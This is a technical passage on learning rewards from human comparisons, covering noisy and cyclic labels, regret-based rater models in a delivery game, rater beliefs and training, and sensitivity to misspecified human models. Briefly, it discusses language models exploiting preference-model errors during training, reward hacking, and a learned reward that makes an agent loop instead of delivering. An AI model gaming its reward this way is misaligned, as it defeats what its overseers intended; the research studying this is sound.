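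Reversing labels that disagree with a reward model can also help. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment that did this in two public datasets of human comparisons, reversing 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, which contains chatbot answers, and 20% in TL;DR, which contains summaries. Reversing them raised the win rate against the starting model after DPO training from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. Many of the reversed labels had probably been wrong, although labels that agree with a reward model may also just be easier to learn.

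Wu's experiments also used HH-RLHF, and participants in the human study agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs, so even a condition with no added reversals contains many errors. These errors may also help explain why Luo and colleagues' method, trained on partly reversed labels, outperformed DPO trained on the original ones. The method gives each label a reliability weight between 0 and 1. It uses the label as given at 1, ignores it at 0.5, and reverses it at 0.

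Such corrections have a limit when each pair has only one label. Luo and colleagues consider a label that is equally likely to be correct or reversed. Even if the true gap d is known, no method can tell which it is with an error rate below

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

When the gap is 1.39, a rater gives their usual answer 80% of the time, and the minimum error is 20%. Finding every reversed label among n labels requires gaps of at least about ln n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 labels. Asking the rater again about a close pair can therefore provide information that no filter can recover from the first answer.

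### Preferences that go round in a circle

A rater may also make the same choice each time a comparison is repeated and still have preferences that no reward function can represent. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward function would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A), which is impossible.

Sensible people can have such preferences. Imagine three chatbot answers ranked as follows:

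| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A rater who judges answers on accuracy, tone and brevity, and chooses whichever is better on two of the three, can prefer A to B for accuracy and tone, B to C for accuracy and brevity, and C to A for brevity and tone. A majority vote among three people who each care about a different one of these criteria produces the same cycle, even though none of them has circular preferences.

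Random changes of mind can also create cycles. Suppose a rater really ranks A above B and B above C, but follows that ranking on each pair only 80% of the time. Their three answers form a cycle 16% of the time, and a rater who answers every pair at random produces one 25% of the time. Researchers therefore need repeated answers to the same three pairs to distinguish a stable cycle from noise.

A general preference model takes two answers as input and predicts the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, rather than giving each answer its own score. This lets it represent a cycle, such as an 80% chance that a rater prefers A to B, and the same chance for B over C and C over A. No single answer is best in that case, but if a chatbot gives each answer a third of the time, raters would prefer its answer half the time against any of the three. Nash learning from human feedback is a method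 for finding balanced policies of this kind.

This flexibility requires more labels. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare the two approaches in a simple case with K answers, n labels for every pair and true preferences that a reward can represent. The general method estimates each pair from its own n labels. The reward method combines the K − 1 comparisons that involve each answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any predicted preference probability stays below

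$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \;\text{(general)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\ln(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \;\text{(reward)}$$

For 95% confidence, the general method needs about 3.5 times as many labels to reach the same upper bound on the error with 10 answers, and about 37 times as many with 100. A neural network that learns from similar pairs would probably need fewer labels than the separate estimates in this example.

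But if preferences really are circular, more labels won't fix the reward model's errors. In the 80% cycle, its best fit predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by 30 percentage points. Estimating each pair separately, with 100 labels per pair, gives a standard error of four points.

Formenti and colleagues argue that a general model's larger potential errors leave more for a language model to exploit during training. They call the argument heuristic, and their experiments don't compare general preference models with reward models. They trained five general models on separate parts of a public dataset, with a language model supplying the labels. On new pairs, the models' average prediction favoured the wrong answer 24.3% of the time. The error rate was 8% on the tenth of pairs where the models agreed most and about 41% on the tenth where they disagreed most.

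They then trained two language models to find such mistakes through a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The first model is trained to write an answer that causes little disagreement among the preference models. The second sees that answer and is trained to write an alternative that causes as much disagreement as possible. After training, 9.6% of the resulting pairs had both high disagreement and a wrong prediction, compared with 4.4% of pairs from the untrained language models.

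Wrong predictions were less common overall with the game (19.4%, against 34.3% for the untrained language models), but a larger share of them could be detected through disagreement, without asking a person first. Formenti and colleagues propose sending the pairs that produce disagreement to human raters, but have not yet tested whether the extra labels would make the preference models harder to exploit.

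## The delivery game: people who judge by something other than summed reward

A consistent rater can still seem to make many mistakes if the program assumes the wrong standard. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car swerving clear with a scrape. Only the scrape carries a penalty, so a rater who adds up the rewards in each clip should prefer the car that is about to crash.

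In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use this example to argue that people don't judge clips by summed reward. They propose that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. To compare the two accounts, they taught people a simple game with known rewards and asked them to judge short clips of it.

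### The task and the raters

A delivery van moves one square at a time on a 10 × 10 grid:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving on white road | −1 |
| Moving on brick | −2 |
| Coin on the square | +1 extra |
| Roadblock on the square | −1 extra |
| Reaching the destination | +50, game ends |
| Hitting a sheep | −50, game ends |

Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but each coin at most cancels the cost of the road, so the van can't make money by driving in circles.

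Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The researchers told participants that the rewards were dollars and the goal was to make the most profit. Participants steered the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then played two rounds on the map used in the experiment. Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. They could also call a tie or answer "can't tell", and the researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

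The researchers kept only 50 of the 143 participants. They removed 58 who did badly on a quiz about the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences on 1,245 different pairs and were probably more careful than an ordinary crowd.

The choice of pairs also affects the results. The researchers listed nearly 30 million possible pairs and deliberately sampled many for which the two accounts imply opposite preferences. With labels from this first batch alone, the summed-reward method produced policies worse than driving at random. They then collected a second batch solely to help that method, and used both batches in the main comparisons.

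### Two formulas for the same choice

The summed-reward account is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

For regret, let V(s) be the highest expected return from situation s until the end of the game. If a clip starts in s₀ and ends in s₁, and the game involves no chance, then

$$\text{regret}(A) = V(s_0) - \big(R(A) + V(s_1)\big)$$

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

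The first line compares the most the van could have earned from its starting point with what it earned during the clip plus the most it can still earn afterwards. The difference is the regret, which is zero for perfect play.

Suppose the van starts six squares from the destination on plain white road. The first five moves have a reward of −1 each and the last has a reward of 50, so the best possible return, V(s₀), is 45. In clip A, the van drives three squares towards the destination. Its summed reward is −3 and the best possible return from where it ends is 48, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0. In clip B, the van drives three squares away from the destination. Its summed reward is also −3, but the best possible return from where it ends is 42, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 42) = 6. The summed-reward formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret formula gives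 clip A a 99.8% chance.

B-Pref's Myopic teacher neglects the start of a clip, whereas a regret rater considers the whole clip and what could happen after it. The Atari contractors may have judged Enduro clips similarly to a regret rater when they rewarded progress towards passing a car.

In a game with chance, the general formula for a clip's regret adds up the shortfall of each decision, V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards. Someone who wins the lottery has a high return, but buying the ticket still has positive regret because the ticket cost more than it was worth on average.

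The accounts agree if both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the game and involve no chance. They differ most on short clips from the middle of a long task, the kind raters usually see in robot and game experiments.

### How well each account predicted people's choices

Knox and colleagues measured how well each formula predicted answers that they had held back from fitting. They used the true rewards and adjusted only the scale:

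| Formula | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Return, start value and end value, weighted freely | 0.548 |

Regret improved on guessing by 0.120, compared with 0.073 for summed reward. Neither formula predicted individual answers very well. Regret's loss of 0.573 means that it typically gave the observed choice a probability of about 56%. Ties account for some of the loss, since each one adds at least 0.69 to the total under either formula. The researchers picked many pairs because the two formulas disagreed on them, so the gap between the formulas might be smaller for ordinary clips.

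The last row shows where regret fails to match people's judgments. After scaling, the fitted weights were 1.0 for the return within the clip, 0.94 for the value of the final position and −0.53 for the value of the starting position. Exact regret would require weights of 1, 1 and −1, and summed reward would require 1, 0 and 0. People therefore gave the final position almost as much weight as the return, but gave the starting position only about half the weight that regret requires. As a result, they gave too much credit to a van that started next to the destination and stayed there.

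Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as in the Atari experiments, did not improve any of the formulas. This surprised Knox and colleagues, but a likely reason is that random answers are easiest to detect when one option is clearly better, and they had already removed everyone who ever chose a collision with a sheep.

### Orderly choices that look like noise

Suppose a rater always prefers the van that drives towards the destination. In every pair, one van picks up a coin, which makes its return 1 higher than the other's. The coin lies on the way to the destination in half the pairs and in the opposite direction in the other half.

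This rater chooses the clip with the higher return exactly half the time, as a coin toss would. The rater makes no mistakes when judged by regret, but judging by summed reward gives a 50% mistake rate and a best-fitting β of zero.

Asking the same questions again would distinguish this rater from the coin-tosser, who would change about half of their answers. A noise estimate from a single round of labels can't distinguish them, because it counts any answer the formula doesn't predict as an error. Raters like this one may account for some of the disagreement between human labels and reference rewards in earlier experiments.

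### Which account leads to better policies

The summed-reward method failed on the first batch of labels partly because some facts about a reward can't be learned from comparisons of return. If every move in the delivery game earned 2 more, driving on white road would earn 1 instead of losing 1, and the best plan would be to drive around forever. But the return of every three-step clip would rise by 6, so a summed-reward rater comparing two of them would give the same answer as before. In the first batch, both clips in a pair always contained the same number of moves before the game ended, so the labels couldn't show whether moving costs money or earns it. The second batch included clips in which the game ended one or two moves earlier.

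A regret rater's answers do change in this case, because the change in reward alters which moves are best. They also show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and staying out gives 0. The gamble is worthwhile if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who always picks the higher return ranks winning first, staying out second and losing last in both cases. A regret rater ranks both outcomes of the gamble above staying out when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9.

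Knox and colleagues prove that if a regret rater gives unlimited labels on every possible pair of clips, those labels determine which policies are best, whether or not the answers contain random error. Clips with zero regret rank highest, and together they contain every best action. Knox and colleagues also prove that labels based on summed reward don't always determine which policies are best.

To see what this means with limited data, the researchers generated 100 random maps. For each account, they generated labels that followed it and then learned from those labels under the same account. They called a policy near-optimal if it got at least 90% of the way from random driving to perfect driving. Regret led to near-optimal policies on more maps at every number of labels, with and without random error. The experiment shows that raters who judge by regret would be more useful, but it doesn't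 test whether people judge that way.

The researchers then trained on the human labels, divided into sets of different sizes. With about 18 to 90 labels per set, the regret method reached near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward method. With about 180 or more, both methods always reached near-optimal policies, though the regret method's average return was nearly always slightly higher. In this small game, misdescribing how raters judge mostly increased the number of labels needed. That result depends on the second batch, since the summed-reward method failed completely without it.

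Regret is also harder to compute, because it depends on the best possible return under each reward function the program tries. In principle, the program would have to solve the game again every time the function changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by calculating in advance how often 70 different policies would run into coins, sheep and so on. For any candidate reward function, the program could then quickly compute each policy's return and use the best results to estimate V. This was practical with six reward features and a hundred squares, but a video game would need a different way to estimate V.

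### Fitting regret as if it were reward

Programs that assume people judge by summed reward have worked well, which is odd if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains this by examining what such a program learns.

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much worse it is than the best action available. It is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. Regret is minus the sum of the advantages in a clip, so the regret formula can also be written as

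$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{A} \text{advantage} - \sum_{B} \text{advantage}\Big)$$

This is the summed-reward formula with advantages in place of rewards. The program fits a number to each step so that the sums explain the rater's choices. When the rater judges by regret, the numbers the program finds are advantages, but it treats them as rewards.

In the delivery game with plain white road, a step towards the destination then gets 0 and a step away gets −2 (one for the move and one for the move back). The highest possible total is 0, which the agent gets by always taking the best step, so the best policy is the same as under the true reward. In simulations on 100 tasks, a standard algorithm needed less experience to learn with the advantage than with the true reward, because the agent could tell after each step whether it had chosen well.

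With limited labels, the program only approximates the advantage. The policy stays good if the learned number for the best action is 0 in every situation, but comparisons of equally long clips don't ensure this, because adding a constant to every step leaves the predictions unchanged. If the program adds 1.5, a step towards the destination is worth 1.5 and a step away is worth −0.5. Driving back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, so the van never makes its delivery. If the constant is too low, every loop loses reward and the agent tries to end the game, even in tasks where it should keep going.

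Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small maps. They compared agents that treated the learned number as a reward to maximise with agents that took the action with the highest number in each situation. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the learned reward of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better.

Continuing each clip past the end of the game with zero-reward steps partly fixes the problem. This gives the program a fixed point for comparison and moves the learned number for the best action closer to 0, though not all the way. Taking the action with the highest learned number avoids the problem entirely if people judge by regret, but it would go wrong if they judged by summed reward.

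The learned advantage is also less reusable than a reward. If the destination moves to another corner, the true rewards still apply, but an agent following the learned advantage would head for the old corner.

For chatbots, the distinction usually makes no difference to the program. Developers fit one number to each answer and train the chatbot to produce answers with high numbers, without adding them up over the conversation. This ignores everything that happens after the answer if the summed-reward account is right, but it is correct under the regret account, because the number already reflects how good the answer is as a step in the conversation. The regret account therefore justifies this procedure better, but that doesn't show that raters think about the rest of the conversation when they judge an answer.

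### What raters believe about the agent

Regret compares a clip with perfect play, both during the clip and after it ends, but a rater may not expect perfect play. Suppose one car takes a short road along a cliff and another takes a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters judge each action by how well things would go if the agent they imagine took over afterwards. Their formula replaces the perfect agent in the regret formula with this imagined one. They argue that raters should ideally imagine the best policy the agent can reach after training, which may be far from perfect.

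They also limit the damage from a wrong belief in a simple case. Suppose raters compare single steps and make no random errors, and training produces a policy that respects every label. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, and the agent discounts future reward by a factor γ per step, then

$$\text{return with the wrong belief} \;\geq\; \text{return with the ideal belief} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

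With γ = 0.9 and an error of 2, the loss is at most 20. If the rater misjudges several actions, the largest error replaces δ.

A simulation on a 7 × 7 grid with a goal and two cliff squares tested the effect of wrong beliefs. The agent could not avoid acting at random some of the time, and a scripted teacher labelled clips on the basis of an assumed rate of random actions. The table gives the trained agent's average return:

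| Rate assumed by the teacher | Actual rate 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. Dandekar and colleagues emphasise the danger of assuming a perfect agent, which led clumsy agents to walk close to the cliff. But in their figures, that assumption never made the result more than about 1.1 worse than the correct belief did, and at an actual rate of 10% it gave a better result. Underrating a perfect agent did much more harm in this small world, making the result between 4.4 and 6.2 worse.

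They then tested whether beliefs affect people's labels. Before comparing clips of a simulated self-driving car, one group watched a video in which the car drove well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in each pair drove legally along the same route, but one drove faster in a way that would be dangerous if done imperfectly. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

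People who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers on average 31 percentage points more often than the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

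Participants' written comments after the videos suggest that the crash lowered their opinion of the car. It may also have reminded them how bad accidents are, which would make them more cautious however well they thought the car drove. The experiment can't separate a change in their beliefs about the car from a change in their priorities, but it shows that what raters see before they start can change their labels.

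Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the agent's known limits or regularly showing them its current behaviour. The training loop of Christiano and colleagues already does some of this, because its clips come from the agent as it learns.

### Teaching raters to fit the formula

One can change the formula to suit the raters, or change how the raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach in the delivery game with three kinds of intervention:

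- They displayed each clip's return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. This requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced.
- They taught people to calculate return or regret and to choose accordingly, with practice and feedback. In one version, the raters then judged clips from a different game, about a spaceship.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The version for summed reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

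In the table, "yes" means the labels fitted the intended account significantly better than a control group's labels did. The last column compares how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies.

| Intervention | Intended account | People (changed / control) | Better fit? | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Better |
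| Lesson, same game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| Lesson, new game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Better |
| New question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | No | Better |

The lesson on summed reward made labels fit the formula better but led to worse policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse policies to the fact that comparisons of return don't reveal everything about a reward. Even raters who choose exactly as a formula assumes help little if their choices leave out information the agent needs.

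The lesson on regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. People taught about regret reported more trouble concentrating than those taught to add up rewards, so the calculation may have tired them. They also had less room to improve, because the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

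Rewording the question had small effects. In a further test, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place and tried two new questions, each meant to make people's choices fit a particular account better. Neither did so significantly. The researchers wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for a third account, based on how things turned out, but it made people's choices fit regret better.

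These results are less certain than they look in the table. The statistical tests compared individual labels, but in the smaller experiments only nine or ten people per group supplied the labels, so one person's habits could affect dozens of data points. The researchers judged the last column from graphs, without a statistical test. After the regret lesson, the learned rewards in the spaceship game were better even though the labels didn't fit regret any better, so some of the apparent improvement may be chance.

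### Measuring preferences or changing them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training people to choose in a certain way changes only how they turn their underlying reward into a choice, and leaves the reward itself the same. They are answering the objection that a programmer who trains raters this way is no longer measuring their preferences.

Their experiments can't settle this, because the researchers gave participants the rewards and told them to maximise profit, so the participants had no personal preferences about the deliveries to distort. In most cases the learned policies scored better on the rewards participants had been taught, which suggests that the interventions helped raters report a goal they had already accepted. The experiments don't show how the interventions would affect values that raters bring with them, such as how much comfort a passenger would give up for speed.

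The objection is weaker for instructions about which part of the behaviour to judge than for instructions about what counts as good. If raters compare only what happens within a clip, and the program later adds up rewards over the whole journey, where the car ends up still counts. An instruction to judge "better decision-making" falls in between, because a rater's answer depends on what they think a good decision is and how capable they believe the agent to be.

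Raters without guidance do not reveal a pure preference either. Asked which path they prefer, one person may judge the outcome and another the decision, so the pooled labels mix two standards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system. With a clear question, the programmer at least knows which formula to fit.

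A fairer test of the objection would have untrained people compare whole journeys by the resulting agents. If they preferred the agents that learned from trained raters, the training would have improved the measurement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored their agents only by the rewards they had taught the raters.

Another option is to show raters longer clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of complete episodes, partly to reduce problems caused by a wrong model of how raters judge. When two episodes start in the same situation and nothing in them is random, return and regret favour the same one, so raters don't need to be taught which to use. But the labels in that paper came from a scripted teacher. A person would have to watch much more for each answer and would give only one judgment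 on perhaps hundreds of decisions.

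## How much a wrong model of the rater distorts the inferred reward

In the delivery game, the regret formula described people's choices better than the summed-reward formula, but both led to good policies when there were enough well-chosen labels. A wrong formula could do much more harm in a larger task. No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model makes the inferred reward slightly wrong or completely wrong.

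The two most direct studies of this question are about demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and a program infers the reward from their actions. Only some of the results apply to comparisons, where a rater chooses between two finished clips instead of choosing among all the available actions at every moment, as a demonstrator does.

### Measuring the two errors

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes the reward by a set of parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The person has true parameters θ\* and acts according to a policy π\*. The program models the person with a different policy π̃, usually one in which better actions are exponentially more likely, and picks the parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable.

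Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*. They don't measure how well an agent performs with the inferred reward, because the agent may later use it in new surroundings, where a tiny difference in reward can cause a large difference in performance.

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π\* and π̃, measured in two ways. The worst-case error is the largest divergence over all situations and reward parameters. The weighted error uses only the true parameters and averages the divergence over the situations the person reaches.

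### A tiny bias with a huge effect

Suppose a person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r(a;\theta) = a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}$$

Small numbers earn more when θ is near 0, and large numbers earn more when θ is near 1. The program assumes that the probability density of each number is proportional to e^r. Under this model, the density at 0.99 is about 1.57 if θ is near 1 and 0.59 if θ is near 0, so from a single choice of 0.99 the program infers that θ is near 1.

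Now suppose the person follows this model with one exception. When θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from an interval of width 10⁻¹⁵ around 0.99. They still land in that interval only about once in 1.7 million choices, and the KL divergence from the model is about 0.00001. But the density at 0.99 is now about 590 million, so anyone who knew about the quirk would infer from the same choice that θ is near 0. The program's error is almost as large as the range of θ allows. (The paper's version uses a choice of exactly 1, where the formula gives zero reward for every θ below 1, so 0.99 makes the point more clearly.)

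Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there can be a person whose worst-case divergence from the model is as small as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions can also be the ones this person is most likely to take.

They consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to apply to exactly the recorded actions. The person in the example favours 0.99 but not 0.990001. The result also concerns one unlucky dataset. If the same person made a thousand choices, 0.99 would almost certainly not be among them.

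### When the damage is limited

A small error in the human model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward if two assumptions hold. The first is that a program with the correct human model would recover the true reward from the data. This assumption rules out ordinary sampling error and cases where several rewards explain the behaviour equally well.

The second assumption is strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Then, on average over datasets,

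$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\times \text{weighted KL divergence}$$

The bound is easiest to derive with unlimited data. The program picks the parameters with the lowest loss. Because the loss curves upwards by at least c, parameters at a distance d from that minimum have a loss at least cd²/2 higher. The true parameters' loss exceeds the minimum by at most the KL divergence. So if d is their distance from the minimum, cd²/2 can't be larger than the divergence, which gives the bound. With unlimited data, this argument needs the curvature only in the assumed model, although Hong and colleagues require it of the person as well.

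The bound is linear in the squared distance. To halve the guaranteed distance itself, one has to cut the divergence to a quarter.

Log-concavity rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. This is reasonable for a choice between chocolate and vanilla, since raising the value of chocolate shouldn't make someone switch to vanilla. But log-concavity fails in a simple navigation task given by Hong and colleagues. The value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so "up" is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Observing the person go up therefore doesn't distinguish a very low θ from a very high one.

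They also bound the divergence for two specific biases. For a short-sighted person with discount factor γ\*, when the program assumes γ̃, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This guarantees that a small enough bias does little harm, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.9, the limit is 1,200. A person who acted completely predictably would have a divergence of only 1.6 from a model that expected random actions.

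### Tests with simulated and real demonstrators

Hong and colleagues first used three small grid worlds. An agent could walk past lava that would trap it to reach a goal worth 3, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The program had to infer the goal's value from two kinds of biased demonstrator. One underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too boldly, and the other was short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. As each bias grew, the divergence and the reward error rose together, and small divergences always came with small reward errors.

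The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated demonstrators either misjudged how much sideways thrust they needed or were still learning the game. The results followed the same pattern.

How much a demonstrator's behaviour reveals about the reward depends on how the demonstrator learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if we assume only that the demonstrator's average shortfall eventually vanishes, the behaviour in general reveals nothing beyond the best action in each situation. Guarantees on the reward itself require a more specific assumption about how the demonstrator behaves, such as Boltzmann choices.

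Ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings of their play and treated it as the true human policy. They then mixed this policy into a near-optimal one in increasing proportions and used each mixture as the assumed model. The error in the inferred reward fell as the share of human behaviour in the mixture rose.

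This result is encouraging, but the test was rather easy. The mixtures approach the true policy in a straight line, whereas a real improvement to a human model may correct one habit and leave another unchanged. Each task also had only one unknown number, so one part of the reward could not mask errors in another.

### The short-sighted agent

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational demonstrator, including optimists, loss-averse people and people who plan only a few steps ahead. They found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a reward than perfectly rational behaviour if the program inferring the reward accounts for the irrationality.

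Suppose one reward lies three steps from the start and another, worth 4, lies eight steps away. Collecting either one ends the task. A program is given the value of the farther reward and must infer from a demonstration whether the nearer one is worth 0 or 1. A perfect planner walks to the farther reward in both cases, so its demonstration doesn't help. A planner that looks only five steps ahead can't see the farther reward, so it takes the nearer one if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0. A program that accounts for this limit can therefore infer the nearer reward's value.

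The same short-sightedness misleads a program that doesn't model it. Suppose the near reward is 1 and the far one is either 4 or 0, with equal chance. The short-sighted planner takes the near reward in both cases, so the program should learn nothing about the far one. If the program assumes Boltzmann choices with β = 1, it gives the near reward a 4.7% chance of being chosen when the far one is worth 4, and a 73% chance when it is worth 0. After one demonstration, it therefore lowers the probability that the far reward is 4 from 50% to 6%.

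Chan and colleagues score such beliefs by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward. In this example, the average loss rises from 0.69 before the demonstration to 1.43 after it, so the program would have done better to ignore the person.

Chan and colleagues found both effects in simulation. In 20 small random tasks, every irrationality except loss aversion had some setting at which a correctly informed program learned more than it did from a perfect planner. In a driving task with four possible rewards, they varied how far ahead the simulated driver planned:

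| Planning horizon | Log loss | Return of the agent trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.856 |

The loss comes from one inference method and the return (higher is better) from another. The driver with the longest horizon revealed almost nothing about its reward, since its loss was close to the 1.386 that a program would get by guessing among the four rewards. That driver merged between two cars whatever its reward was, while drivers with shorter horizons sometimes left the road to overtake if they valued speed highly.

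When the program wrongly assumed Boltzmann choices, the damage was much larger than the differences between the irrationalities, and inference could be worse than no inference. Part of this may come from the β of 10 that Chan and colleagues assumed, because a high β makes the program more confident, and a wrong model does more harm when the program is confident in it. In the example above, β = 10 would raise the average loss to 15, while β = 0.1 would leave it at 0.70, barely worse than no inference.

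An approximate model of the rater was often good enough. When the program assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength, it usually still did better than with the Boltzmann assumption. It also did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, such as a fixed horizon for a steep discount.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Neither paper tested comparisons, though one of Chan and colleagues' proofs comes close because it concerns a single choice between two actions. They show that Boltzmann choices can reveal the reward completely where perfect choices reveal nothing, for the same reason that an oracle's labels don't show the size of a gap. But their measure assumes that the exact probability of each choice is known. Estimating those probabilities from real raters takes many answers to the same pair, since a single answer between two clips carries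 at most one bit of information.

A rater comparing two options has only two possible answers, so the example of the number 0.99 does not apply to comparisons. That example needs infinitely many possible actions, so that a person can favour one point without changing their overall behaviour. With two answers, if the KL divergence for a pair is below 0.0002, the assumed and real chances of choosing A can't differ by more than one percentage point.

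But a small difference in probability can still cause a large error in the inferred reward if the true reward gap is wide. Suppose the true gap is 20 and the rater slips once in 10,000 answers. The Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 then fits a gap of 9.2, an error of 10.8, although the KL divergence is under 0.001. If slips become rarer while the gap grows wider, the divergence can approach zero while the error grows without limit.

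The linear bound does carry over in a limited form. For a gap g, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss is σ(g)σ(−g), which is 0.25 at a gap of zero and falls quickly as the gap widens. The constant c therefore depends on the largest gap allowed. This table applies the bound to a rater who answers at random 10% of the time, with unlimited labels on one pair. The largest gap allowed is the true one:

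| True gap | Fitted gap | KL divergence | Squared error | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 0.039 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 0.20 | 26 | 1,200 |

The guarantee is tight when the two options in a pair have similar rewards, but almost useless when one is clearly better. It also applies to reward gaps, or to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. A neural network's output doesn't depend on its weights in this way, so the assumption generally fails for the reward networks in the Atari and robot experiments.

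Some biases matter less in comparisons than in demonstrations. A demonstrator who underestimates the chance of slipping will plan badly, but the same false belief has no effect on a rater who adds up the rewards in two finished clips, because that rater doesn't need to predict anything. The belief does matter if the rater judges by regret, since regret depends on what could have happened.

### The scale of the reward

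Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the reward, so a rater with β = 2 and a reward gap of 1 chooses A exactly as often as one with β = 1 and a gap of 2. This doesn't matter to an agent that only maximises the inferred reward, but it does matter when the agent has to weigh that reward against a quantity known from another source. Suppose a robot can make a delivery, and each trip uses electricity with a known cost of 1. A careful rater's labels give the delivery a fitted value of 2, while those of a careless rater with the same tastes give it 0.5. The robot makes the trip only if it learned from the careful rater. The same problem arises when a program combines several kinds of feedback, because it has to weight each kind by its reliability.

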